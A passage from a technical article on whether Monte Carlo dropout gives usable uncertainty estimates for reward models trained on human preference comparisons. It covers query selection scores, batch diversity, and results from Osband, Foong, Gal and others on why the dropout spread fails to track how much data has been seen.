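For each pair, three of the five masks favour the first clip, so the two pairs have the same disagreement. But all the samples for pair A predict nearly a tie, so the person's answer would hardly favour one sample over another. The samples for pair B make confident but conflicting predictions, so any answer would count heavily against some of them. Predictive entropy is slightly higher for pair A, so choosing by entropy would select the less informative pair. The gap is wider if the designer computes entropy from a single run of the whole network. If that run gives the average differences, 0.06 for pair A and 1 for pair B, the entropies are 0.999 and 0.84 bits.

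Bayes' rule shows where the 0.80 bits come from. Each of the five reward functions starts with a probability of 20 per cent. The two that predicted the second clip of pair B therefore have a combined 40 per cent, which falls to 2 per cent if the person picks the first clip and rises to 96 per cent if the person picks the second. For pair A, every probability stays between 17 and 23 per cent whichever clip the person picks. Retraining a real dropout network instead leaves every mask as likely as before and changes the network weights that the masks share, so the calculated gain is only a guide to what the network will learn.

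When the return differences vary little across masks, the information gain is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\text{Var}[D]}{2 \ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the weight that a comparison had in the linear formula, so a label is still more useful when the odds are near even, other things equal. Pair A scores low because its variance is only 0.034. Apart from the conversion to bits, the score is Wager and colleagues' dropout penalty, so retraining tends to lower the scores of pairs that already have labels.

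Ranking pairs by disagreement amounts to treating every sample as certain. If each $p_k$ were exactly 0 or 1, the second term of the information gain would be zero, leaving $h(f)$, which ranks pairs in the same order as $f(1-f)$. Houlsby and colleagues object that counting votes ignores the samples' confidence. Both vote-counting and predictive entropy did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy examples at the boundary between two classes.

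One advantage of ignoring confidence is that disagreement depends only on the signs of the differences, so it stays the same if every reward is ten times larger. The same change would raise pair A's information gain from 0.006 to 0.37 bits. Shin and colleagues' formula for the gain multiplies the returns by a factor $\beta$, which represents how reliably people choose the better clip, and a wrong value of $\beta$ distorts the ranking. Information gain is the better score in principle, but it depends more on the scale of the samples, and Gal and Ghahramani warn that dropout does not calibrate this scale. Information gain still did best overall in Zhou and Biyik's experiments with five ways of approximating the posterior, followed by disagreement and then entropy.

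### The number of samples

An ensemble of seven networks, the default for Shin and colleagues, can produce only four disagreement values (0, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.24), while 30 dropout masks can produce sixteen. In a pool of 150,000 pairs where the true share of samples favouring the first clip is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of the pairs (37,500) would tie for the top score with seven networks, compared with about 4,800 with 30 masks. Dropout provides this finer ranking without training 23 more networks.

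However, much of the finer ranking is noise. With 30 masks, an estimate of $f$ near one half has a standard error of 0.09, nearly three times the 0.033 gap between adjacent possible values. Using 100 masks reduces the standard error to 0.05. Extra samples are less necessary for breaking ties with information gain, because it uses the probabilities themselves, and even two or three networks rarely give two pairs exactly the same score.

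Shin and colleagues' results with a simulated hopping robot fit this explanation, though only weakly. When they chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement, the robot's return rose from 1,025 with three networks to 1,116 with seven, then fell to 1,100 with fourteen. When they used information gain, the return barely changed between three networks and seven (1,089 and 1,092), then rose to 1,129 with fourteen. Each figure is based on only three random seeds.

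Using more masks makes a score more precise, but the score stays misleading if the masks poorly represent which reward functions are plausible. Zhou and Biyik varied the number of masks from 5 to 150 and saw no steady improvement. The log-likelihood of held-out labels, where higher is better, was −0.77 with 5 masks, −0.82 with 50 and −0.63 with 150.

### Choosing several pairs at once

People usually label pairs in batches, since retraining after every answer would keep them waiting. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, a session has between 50 and 200 queries. Filling a batch with the highest-scoring pairs tends to select near-copies of the same pair. Two clips that start a few frames apart in one recording have almost the same summed features, so their returns are nearly equal under every mask. If one of them belongs to a high-scoring pair, replacing it with the other gives a pair with almost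 the same score.

The second copy of pair B adds only 0.12 bits, much less than its score of 0.80, because asking two people about the pair yields 0.92 bits in total. Pair C has differences of +4, +3, −5, −4 and −3 under the same five masks. It has the same disagreement and information gain as pair B, but it splits the masks into different groups. Asking about B and C together therefore yields 1.59 bits, almost the sum of their separate scores.

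*BatchBALD* searches for the batch with the highest joint gain. But $b$ pairs have $2^b$ possible combinations of answers, more than a thousand for ten pairs, so larger batches require approximations. The usual remedy is a diversity filter, which selects high-scoring pairs and then drops those that resemble each other.

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies such a filter to simulated robots. It uses an ensemble of three networks instead of dropout, and scores each pair's uncertainty as the highest predicted probability minus the lowest. This score suits a small ensemble, but with 100 dropout masks it would depend entirely on the two most extreme predictions. *DUO* discards the pairs on which all three networks pick the same winner and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. It represents each remaining pair as a list of predicted reward differences, one for each time step, and groups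 similar lists with a standard clustering algorithm. People then see only the pair closest to the centre of each group. The number of groups adapts to the data, so a repetitive batch leads to fewer questions.

Feng and colleagues compare predicted rewards because clips can look very different and still be equally bad. A filter based on appearance might fill the batch with many kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues had tried a filter of roughly that kind, which spread the batch out according to the robot's recorded states, and found it no better than random choice. Feng and colleagues' filter improved their results, so what counts as "different" seems to matter, although the two systems also differ in other ways. They acknowledge that predicted rewards may hide some features of the clips. One pair may differ in speed and another in posture, yet both can have the same list of reward differences.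 Pairs can also be described by their differences $D_1, \dots, D_K$ across dropout masks, which show directly whether two pairs divide the samples in the same way.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with text, where choosing language-model comparisons by a naive estimate of epistemic uncertainty leads to redundant examples.

Even a varied batch of informative pairs may provide information the agent doesn't need. A label could reveal almost a full bit about how a robot should move while lying on its back, which hardly matters once the robot has learned to stay upright. None of the three scores accounts for this. Feng and colleagues build their pool mainly from clips that the current policy is likely to produce, because the reward model's accuracy on other clips does little to improve that policy.

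Zhou and Biyik avoided batches by asking for one comparison at a time, 60 in all, and updating the model after each. This prevents duplicates only if each label lowers the scores of similar pairs, as it does in the linear case. In a dropout network, that reduction has to come from changes in the weights and features.

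## Why the spread does not shrink as comparisons accumulate

Ordinary dropout training does not guarantee that new labels will lower the scores of similar pairs. The closed-form variance for a masked last layer contains no term for the number of comparisons. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a related result for networks of any shape.

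### Duplicating the data

Suppose that training finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_z\big[L_n(\theta, z)\big] + \mathcal{R}(\theta),$$

where $L_n(\theta, z)$ is the loss on comparison $n$ under mask $z$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty on the weights, such as weight decay. Lemma 1 of the paper states that duplicating the whole dataset, any number of times, leaves the distribution of the network's outputs across masks unchanged.

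If every comparison appears $c$ times, the sum becomes $c$ times larger, but training divides it by $cN$ instead of $N$. The average is therefore unchanged for every $\theta$. The penalty does not depend on the data, so the same weights minimise the whole expression. The mask probabilities are also unchanged, so the outputs have the same distribution.

Unlike the dropout spread, a posterior narrows as comparisons accumulate. If a second set of people gave exactly the same answers as the first, each comparison would contribute twice to the matrix $H$ of the linear case, and the posterior variance in well-covered directions would fall by about half.

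Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and real datasets do not grow by exact copying. But fresh comparisons have much the same effect in the long run. If they keep coming from the same source, the average loss approaches a fixed function of the weights. The trained weights then tend to converge, and so does the spread, usually to a value above zero.

### Ten comparisons or a thousand

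Suppose the clips in every pair differ only by one unit of speed, and people prefer the faster clip, $A$, 80 per cent of the time. The reward has a single weight $w$ on speed, the keep probability is $q = ½$, and the prior is weak enough to ignore.

When the mask switches the speed unit off, $R(A) - R(B)$ is zero whatever $w$ is, so training can't improve the loss. When the unit is on, the difference is $w/q = 2w$, and the loss is lowest when $\text{sigmoid}(2w) = 0.8$. This gives $2w = \ln 4 = 1.386$, and hence $w = 0.693$. Half of the dropout samples therefore put the return difference at 0 and half put it at 1.386, for a standard deviation of 0.693. They give the faster clip a 50 or an 80 per cent chance of winning, so the information gain from another label is

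$$h(0.65) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(0.5) + h(0.8)\big] = 0.934 - 0.861 = 0.073 \text{ bits}.$$

For the Gaussian posterior, each comparison adds $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ to $H$. After $N$ comparisons, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{0.16N}$, and the information gain from one more comparison is about $0.72/N$ bits.

| Comparisons | Posterior standard deviation | Posterior information gain | Dropout standard deviation | Dropout information gain |
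|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.072 bits | 0.69 | 0.073 bits |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0072 bits | 0.69 | 0.073 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.00072 bits | 0.69 | 0.073 bits |

The two standard deviations are equal at about 13 comparisons with a dropout rate of 0.5, and at about 36 with a rate of 0.1. The dropout rate therefore determines the number of comparisons at which the spread is right.

Dropout also gets the prediction wrong here. People choose the faster clip 80 per cent of the time, but the average over masks gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning and the whole network gives it 67 per cent. More labels don't close this gap. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) report a related failure, in which dropout gave the true model zero probability on problems whose exact posterior is known. In the speed example, dropout gives probability only to the values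 0 and 1.386, so a true difference of 1.3 would get none.

### What this does to a query loop

The model now has a second weight, for height, with its own unit to mask. People compared 1,000 pairs that differ only in speed and again chose the faster clip 80 per cent of the time. They compared 10 pairs that differ only in height and chose the higher clip in 6. For a new height pair, the dropout samples are 0 and $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$, and the information gain is 0.007 bits.

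Dropout therefore scores another speed comparison as ten times more informative than another height comparison. Under the Gaussian posterior, the height comparison is about a hundred times more informative (0.07 bits against 0.0007). The speed comparison's dropout score stays at 0.073 bits as long as people keep splitting 80 to 20, so the loop keeps selecting speed pairs until the pool runs out of them. A diversity filter can limit the speed pairs in one batch, but the next batch starts from the same scores. Selecting pairs by disagreement instead does not help in this example, because half of the masks predict a preference for the faster clip and the other half predict a tie, which puts disagreement at its maximum.

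Osband and colleagues prove that the same defect harms an agent that acts on dropout samples. Their agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities ½ and ½ + ε. Each time, it draws one sample and picks the machine with the higher estimate. The mask may switch off every unit behind the better machine's estimate, in which case the agent picks the worse machine at least half the time. The chance of this never disappears, however long the agent plays, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With a posterior that narrows properly, they would grow only logarithmically. Osband and colleagues note that the proof's lower bound is very conservative. With 20 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the chance that all of them are off is about one in a million.

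### Weight decay that weakens with the data

One objection is that Lemma 1 keeps the penalty $\mathcal{R}$ fixed as data accumulate. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the weight decay coefficient is $q\,l^2/(2N)$, so duplicating the dataset halves it and changes the fitted weights. Lemma 1 as stated therefore does not apply to a network trained as they prescribe.

The speed example shows what difference this makes. Let $D_{\text{on}}$ be the return difference when the unit is on, and set the prior length-scale $l$ to 1. The keep probability multiplies both the loss and the penalty, so it cancels, and the minimum satisfies

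$$\text{sigmoid}(D_{\text{on}}) + \frac{D_{\text{on}}}{N} = 0.8.$$

| Comparisons | $D_{\text{on}}$ | Dropout standard deviation | Posterior standard deviation, same prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.079 |

The spread now depends on the amount of data, but it grows with more comparisons when it should shrink. As the penalty weakens, the weight grows towards the value that best fits the labels, and the spread grows with it. In any network with a masked last layer, scaling all of that layer's weights by the same factor scales the mean difference and its spread equally. Stronger weight decay could therefore reduce the spread, but it would also shrink the predicted preference.

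Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) write in *Concrete Dropout* that a network with a fixed dropout rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by using smaller weights, and that with weights near zero it can't explain the data. They conclude that the dropout rate must fall as data accumulate and should reach zero in the limit of infinite data.

### Learning the dropout rate

Designers can look for a suitable rate by training many networks and comparing them on held-out data, but this is expensive, and in reinforcement learning they would have to repeat it whenever the agent collected more data. Concrete Dropout instead adjusts the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. For a layer with $J$ input units, the objective is

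$$\text{average loss} + \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{q\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2 - J\,\mathcal{H}(q)\right], \qquad \mathcal{H}(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The new term, $\mathcal{H}(q)$, is the entropy of one unit's coin flip. Ordinary dropout can omit this term because it is constant when $q$ is fixed. The entropy is largest at $q = 0.5$, so it pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5, while the average loss usually pulls the rate towards zero. The factor $1/N$ weakens the entropy's pull as data accumulate, and a larger $J$ strengthens that pull.

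Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in $q$ would change the loss, but a unit that is either on or off doesn't respond smoothly to $q$. Gal and colleagues therefore replace each coin flip by

$$\tilde{z} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With the temperature $t$ at 0.1, $\tilde{z}$ is usually close to 0 or 1, and it changes smoothly with $q$.

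In their first test, they fitted noisy points along a straight line with a network of three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell, and the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero with enough data, while the rates in the later layers changed relatively little. They also trained a network to predict how a cart with a hanging pendulum would move. Both the rates and the uncertainty fell as the agent practised, and the agent matched the reward of an earlier system that used a fixed rate of 0.1.

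A learned dropout rate can make the spread fall, but it may not fall by the right amount. In the straight-line test the data grew a thousandfold, which should cut a posterior standard deviation about 32-fold. Under the last-layer formula, lowering the rate from 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4 cuts the spread by a factor of 1.2 to 2 if the weights stay the same, so changes in the weights would have to account for the rest. Osband and colleagues object more generally, in a footnote, that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation asymptotically but doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation converges or how close it is to exact Bayesian inference.

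In the speed example, a learned rate makes the spread collapse much too fast. Minimising the objective over $q$ as well, with $J = 1$ and $l = 1$, gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = N\big(\ln 2 - C\big) - \frac{D_{\text{on}}^2}{2},$$

where $C$ is the average cross-entropy loss when the unit is on. The right side grows in proportion to $N$, so the dropout rate falls exponentially. At 10 comparisons the rate is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.37, compared with 0.57 for the posterior. At 100 comparisons the rate is about one in a hundred million, and the standard deviation is 0.0001 instead of 0.24.

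This happens because a single masked unit allows only two reward functions, one in which speed contributes nothing to the reward and one in which it contributes exactly $D_{\text{on}}$. The learned rate measures how plausible the first is relative to the second. A hundred comparisons establish that speed matters but leave uncertainty about how much. Hron and colleagues left open whether the repaired dropout objective gives a sensible approximation of the posterior, and in this small case it does not.

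A wide layer behaves differently because all its units usually share one rate and the entropy term is $J$ times larger. Sharing a rate is a drawback for rewards because when thousands of speed comparisons push the rate down, the spread, with the weights held fixed, also falls for pairs that differ in height, even if nobody has compared such pairs.

Gaussian dropout, another way to learn the amount of noise, multiplies each unit's output by a Gaussian random number with mean 1 and a trainable variance. Its Bayesian version uses a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of each weight's size. The total probability under this prior is infinite, and Hron and colleagues prove that the posterior generally has the same problem. Their worked example has the same form as a single Bradley-Terry comparison between clips one unit apart in speed. The posterior has infinite mass both near a weight of zero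 and among very large weights, so it has no mean or variance for dropout to approximate. Cutting off the extremes of the prior makes the posterior's total mass finite, but its mean can approach zero, infinity or any positive number, depending on how the cut-offs widen.

This objection does not apply to the on-off masks used here, which are paired with an ordinary Gaussian prior. But Hron and colleagues found that on-off masks can make the divergence undefined, and the same problem arises in Gaussian dropout when one random number multiplies a whole row of weights. Every sampled row is then a multiple of one fixed row, and a continuous prior gives zero probability to the set of those multiples.

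### Spreading a preference over many units

The speed example has one unit, but a real reward model may have hundreds that respond to speed. If $J$ identical units share the weight equally and $q = ½$, the spread is the mean difference divided by $\sqrt{J}$, because the units are dropped independently and the resulting variations partly cancel. A deep network's spread could therefore shrink at a fixed dropout rate if its features became more redundant.

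A result from Gal and Ghahramani shows how a network's weights can compensate for its dropout rate. When they trained one kind of network on atmospheric carbon dioxide data, its uncertainty was initially higher at a dropout rate of 0.2 than at 0.1, but by the end of training the uncertainty at the two rates was almost indistinguishable. They suggest that both were converging to the uncertainty of the underlying Gaussian process. However, the experiment varied the dropout rate and not the amount of data.

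To match the posterior in the speed example, the number of redundant units would have to grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, from about 31 units for 100 comparisons to 310 for 1,000 and 3,100 for 10,000. Training with dropout does favor redundancy, because Wager and colleagues' penalty is smaller when many units share a preference. But that penalty is an average per comparison, so it favors redundancy no more strongly at 10,000 comparisons than at 100. Lemma 1 also applies to redundant networks.

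Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, work out the case where $J$ units with equal weights learn to output the average $\bar{y}$ of some measurements. The variance across masks is

$$\frac{J\,q(1-q)\,\bar{y}^2}{(Jq + 1 - q)^2},$$

which falls roughly as $1/J$ and does not involve the number of measurements. With 500 units, an average of 10 and a dropout rate of 0.2, it comes to 0.050, and they measured 0.058 after training on 3,200 points. The points had a standard deviation of 1, so a posterior for their average would have a variance of about 0.0003. The authors describe their experiments as confirming that the amount of data has no effect, but they varied the rate and the noise and never the number of points, so this part of their argument rests on the formula.

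They also found one way for a network to remove its spread completely. When the target was a constant plus noise, a network with a bias on its output set all its weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias, which dropout does not mask. A reward model trained on comparisons can't remove its spread this way, because an output bias cancels from every comparison.

Experiments that vary the amount of data show that the spread often falls even when the dropout rate is fixed. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained image classifiers with a dropout rate of 0.3 on nested datasets, from 0.5 per cent of the training images up to all of them. They measured the information gain averaged over test images. It fell at every step to a larger dataset on MNIST, at 92 per cent of steps on photographs of house numbers, and at 77 per cent on CIFAR-10,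 which contains small photographs in ten classes. Ensembles did no better on the first two and much worse on CIFAR-10, at 42 per cent. Using a dropout rate of 0.5, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, again found a steady fall on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

These results rule out a broad reading of Lemma 1, in which the spread never responds to new data. They do not show that the spread falls at the right speed, because the percentages measure how often the information gain fell, not by how much. Information gain can also fall even if the scores do not narrow. For two classes, it is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)\,\text{Var}[D]$, and more training images make a digit classifier nearly certain, which drives $p(1-p)$ towards zero. When people split 80 to 20, $p(1-p)$ stays at 0.16 however many comparisons they make, so information gain can fall only if the variance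 does.

Fellaji and colleagues also varied the width of their networks. They expected larger networks to be more uncertain, since more parameters allow more ways to fit the same data. But wider dropout networks had a lower information gain in every step on two of the datasets, and in 88 per cent of steps on CIFAR-10. Redundancy would produce this result, although the authors say the exact cause is unknown.

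In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *BatchEnsemble* (2020), different dropout masks disagreed less often when the network trained on more data. The reported results seem to favour the critics, because they show the same diversity whether the network trained on 100, 50 or 20 per cent of the images. But the paper measures diversity as the fraction of test images on which two masks disagree, divided by the error rate. Dropout's error rate was 4.6 per cent with all the data and 15.5 per cent with a fifth of it, so for the ratio to stay constant, the masks must have disagreed roughly three times as often with the smaller dataset.

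A posterior should also narrow more where there are data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a curve to 15, 50 and 150 points, leaving a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network were both more uncertain inside the gap than around the training points. The dropout network's uncertainty was about the same everywhere, at all three dataset sizes. Only an ensemble of dropout networks trained from different random starts resembled the other two methods more closely.

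## What the spread measures instead of ignorance

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that dropout at a fixed rate describes "risk" (aleatoric uncertainty) rather than "uncertainty" (epistemic uncertainty). The 2018 paper that contains Lemma 1 repeats the argument in an appendix and corrects one derivation.

### Risk and uncertainty

Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference between uncertainty and risk with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. As the flips accumulate, uncertainty about the coin's chance of heads shrinks, and beliefs narrow around one half. The risk remains because the next flip is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

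Confusing uncertainty about the average reward with randomness in the reward itself leads to bad decisions even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose an agent knows that one slot machine pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always pays 0.9. If it samples from its beliefs about the average payouts, it always picks the second machine. If it samples from the possible payouts, it picks the first machine half the time, no matter how much experience it has, and earns 0.4 less on average each time it does.

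Their dropout example is the kind of averaging layer that Verdoja and Kyrki also analysed. Whatever the strength of the weight decay, the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of its predictions satisfy

$$\sigma = \mu \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{qJ}}.$$

With 100 units and $q = ½$, the spread stays at a tenth of the prediction as measurements accumulate. Risk also wouldn't shrink with more data, but it would depend on how noisy the measurements are, and the formula has no term for that noise. If the measurements average 5, the spread is about 0.5, whether every measurement equals 5 or they range from −20 to 30.

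The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for the noise in people's answers. After thousands of labels for one pair split 60 to 40, the return difference should be 0.41 with almost no spread, because the sigmoid converts 0.41 into a 60% probability of preference. Any spread that the dropout masks add then reflects neither label noise nor ignorance. If the dropout samples have a standard deviation of 1 around 0.41, about a sixth of the label's total variance counts as epistemic under the variance formula, although further labels would teach the designer nothing about this pair.

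### Disagreement as a rescaled close call

The closed form for a masked last layer shows what disagreement responds to. If there are many units and no few of them dominate, the central limit theorem makes the masked return difference approximately Gaussian. Call its mean $m$ and its standard deviation $s$. The fraction of masks that favour the first clip is then $f \approx \Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Disagreement is $f(1-f)$, so it depends only on the ratio

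$$\frac{|m|}{s} = \frac{\left|\sum_j w_j d_j\right|}{\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2 d_j^2}}.$$

The disagreement is 0.25 when the ratio is 0, 0.13 when it is 1 and 0.02 when it is 2. Choosing pairs by disagreement therefore means choosing those whose predicted rewards are closest relative to the mask noise. For a given network, changing the dropout rate multiplies every ratio by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

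The rescaling does make a difference. Two clips can have a small return difference because they are nearly identical, or because they differ greatly in ways that cancel. The second kind of pair has a larger $s$ and gets a higher score, which makes sense because a label on near-identical clips adds little information. But $s$ does not indicate whether people have compared such clips before. *RewardUQ* separates methods that estimate uncertainty about the reward from those that use only the gap between two scores, which reflects uncertainty about which response people will prefer. By this derivation, dropout disagreement is closer to the second group.

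Under the Bradley-Terry model, a return difference near zero means that people split about evenly. So as the reward model improves, the pairs it scores almost equally are increasingly the ones people disagree on. For example, 100 units with $q = ½$ might score two pairs of summaries. In the first pair, a short summary competes with a detailed one, and 1,000 people have already split 60 to 40 on similar pairs. Fifty units add a total of 4.41 for brevity, and the other fifty subtract a total of 4.00 for missing detail. In the second pair, the summaries differ in a way that nobody has judged, and each unit happens to add 0.02.

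| | Familiar pair, people split 60–40 | Unfamiliar pair, confident guess |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference $m$ | 0.41 | 2 |
| Mask noise $s$ | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 0.49 | 10 |
| Disagreement | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Information gain from dropout samples | 0.10 bits | 0.003 bits |

Both scores are higher for the familiar pair, information gain by a factor of more than 30. Under a Gaussian posterior, one more label on the familiar pair would provide about 0.0007 bits. If the posterior variance for the unfamiliar pair were still 1, a label on that pair would provide about 0.08 bits, about a hundred times as much.

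With masks in deeper layers, the return difference is no longer a sum of independent terms, so the formula for $s$ no longer holds. Disagreement still depends only on $|m|/s$ if the samples are roughly Gaussian, but $s$ must be estimated from the samples. It can vary across pairs in more complicated ways, and in principle it could be larger where data are scarce.

### Features that never differed

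Suppose the clips within each training comparison never differ in height off the ground, so the height feature always has $d_j = 0$. Its weight $w_j$ then has no effect on the loss under any mask. The only remaining term that involves $w_j$ is the weight decay $c\,w_j^2$, which is smallest at $w_j = 0$.

For a new pair that differs only in height, every dropout sample therefore gives a return difference of exactly zero, so the spread and the information gain are both zero. A Gaussian posterior also has a mean of zero, but it keeps the full prior variance $1/\lambda$. With a variance of 1, a label would provide 0.135 bits. A query loop based on dropout would treat this pair as a known tie and never select it for labeling.

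In practice, the weight may not reach zero. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and $c = 0.001$, the penalty takes about 350,000 steps to halve a weight. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, can remove the same weight within a few hundred steps if the penalty is part of the loss. If the weight remains, the spread is proportional to the weight's random starting value, so it measures ignorance no better.

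Deep networks also rarely have a feature that is exactly constant across the training clips. A unit that responds to height probably responds to speed too, so the speed comparisons determine its weight. A pair that differs only in height gets whatever mean and spread those weights imply. The exact zero is therefore a limiting case, but the defect remains, because the spread in a direction without data still comes from weights that the network learned for other purposes.

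Ensembles don't automatically avoid this. If every member is trained with weight decay, every member sets the height weight to zero. Osband and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary ensemble fits eleven points exactly and has almost no uncertainty anywhere, even outside the range of the data. Their remedy is to add a fixed random function to each member before training. On familiar inputs, the trainable part of the network learns to compensate for this function. In the height example there is nothing to compensate for, so each member keeps its own random height weight, and the variance across members equals the prior variance. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that this procedure yields exact posterior samples if suitable noise is also added to the labels.

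Researchers compared dropout with ensembles that include untrained functions on grids where an agent earns a reward only by moving right at every step, and each move carries a small penalty. An agent that sees no reward and has no uncertainty about unseen rewards soon stops exploring. The ensembles kept finding the reward on grids of up to 60 rows. Dropout did not scale to large grids, even after the researchers tuned its rate and tried drawing a new mask at each step or only once per episode.

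### Between regions of data

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that dropout cannot represent a rise in uncertainty between two well-covered regions of input space if the network has a single hidden layer of rectified linear units and dropout is not applied to the inputs. The variance at any point between two inputs is at most the larger of the variances at those inputs.

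The proof uses the same sum as the last-layer formula. A rectified linear unit outputs zero up to some threshold and rises in a straight line beyond it. Its square is convex, meaning it never bulges upwards, and a weighted sum of such functions is also convex. Better training or a different prior cannot change the variance's convexity. When Foong and colleagues trained a network directly to match a variance curve with a bump in the middle, the dropout variance came out almost flat. However, the theorem applies to the score of a single input. The variance of a difference between two scores need not be convex, so a reward model is somewhat less constrained than the theorem suggests.

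Convex variance would be appropriate if the exact posterior also had it, as it does for a linear model. Foong and colleagues tested this on two clusters of points in the plane, using a network with 50 hidden units. They compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior, and with a Gaussian process that represents exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Both reference methods gave almost the same uncertainty, which was much higher between the clusters than at them, while dropout's uncertainty was no higher between the clusters than near the data.

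Depth removes the restriction in theory. With two hidden layers, some setting of the weights makes the dropout mean and variance match any continuous curves as closely as desired, at any dropout rate. For rewards, this result is limited because it covers the variance of each output separately, whereas the uncertainty of a comparison also depends on how the two scores vary together. It also requires unmasked inputs, although Gal and Ghahramani's derivation calls for masks before every layer of weights. Foong and colleagues construct a counterexample with masked inputs in which, at any depth, two points with substantially different predictions cannot both have small variance.

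Training also fails to find the good settings. Along the line between the two clusters, dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small in the middle and somewhat too large at the clusters. Extra layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from weights that already matched a reference posterior, the extra uncertainty in the middle still disappeared. They conclude that the training objective is at least part of the cause.

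*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) disputes how general the failure is. It shows a network with three layers of 100 units that is clearly more uncertain between two groups of points, though less so than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But that network gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution, so the example is weak evidence about dropout.

Foong and colleagues then measured the practical consequences on a dataset of 11,934 records about the condition of ships' engines, which they picked because active learning had failed on it. They started each model with 5 random records and added 50 more, one at a time, always taking the record with the highest predictive variance. The table shows the error on held-out records, on a scale where always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

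| Hidden layers | Dropout, chosen records | Dropout, random records | Gaussian process, chosen records | Gaussian process, random records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing records by dropout variance tripled the error. Dropout did best with three layers, where it reduced the error by about a tenth, while the Gaussian process cut its error by a factor of three or more. Choosing by dropout variance led to repeated sampling from clusters that had already been sampled heavily, because the variance there did not fall.

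### Predicting several labels at once

A test of single predictions can fail to distinguish risk from uncertainty. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a fair coin, which is all risk, and a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, which is all uncertainty. Both have an even chance of heads on the next flip. Over two flips, the fair coin gives each of the four sequences a probability of a quarter, while the trick coin always lands the same way both times, so only a joint prediction of several flips reveals the difference. Information gain relies on the same difference, because one flip provides no information about the fair coin's bias and one bit about the trick coin's.

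Their benchmark applies the idea to neural networks. A random network with two hidden layers of 50 units assigns one of two labels, with some noise, to points in the plane. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points and predicts new labels one or ten at a time. The researchers tuned every method's settings by grid search, including the dropout rate. The scores are divergences from the true label probabilities, so lower is better.

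| Method | Single labels | Ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with untrained random functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Slow posterior sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ordinary network predicts each label independently, as if every coin were fair. Dropout improved on that network's joint score by only 1.5 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the ensemble with random functions and 31 per cent for posterior sampling. Ordinary ensembles did about as poorly as dropout. These results support Osband's claim better than the averaging example does, because the labels are binary and the likelihood is the kind reward models use. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) again found that tuned methods performed about equally on single labels but differed significantly on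 joint ones.

The joint score also predicted how well the methods made decisions. Osband, Wen and colleagues had each method choose among 1,000 actions in each of 50,000 rounds by drawing one sample and taking the action that looked best. They left out posterior sampling because it was too slow. Methods with better joint predictions lost much less reward, while the quality of single predictions was not significantly related to the losses. The pattern held when they varied the width and activation function of the data-generating network. All these problems are synthetic, and the prediction tasks have only two input dimensions, so the benchmark is better at exposing a basic flaw than at measuring how much that flaw harms a large reward model.

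### When close calls are good questions

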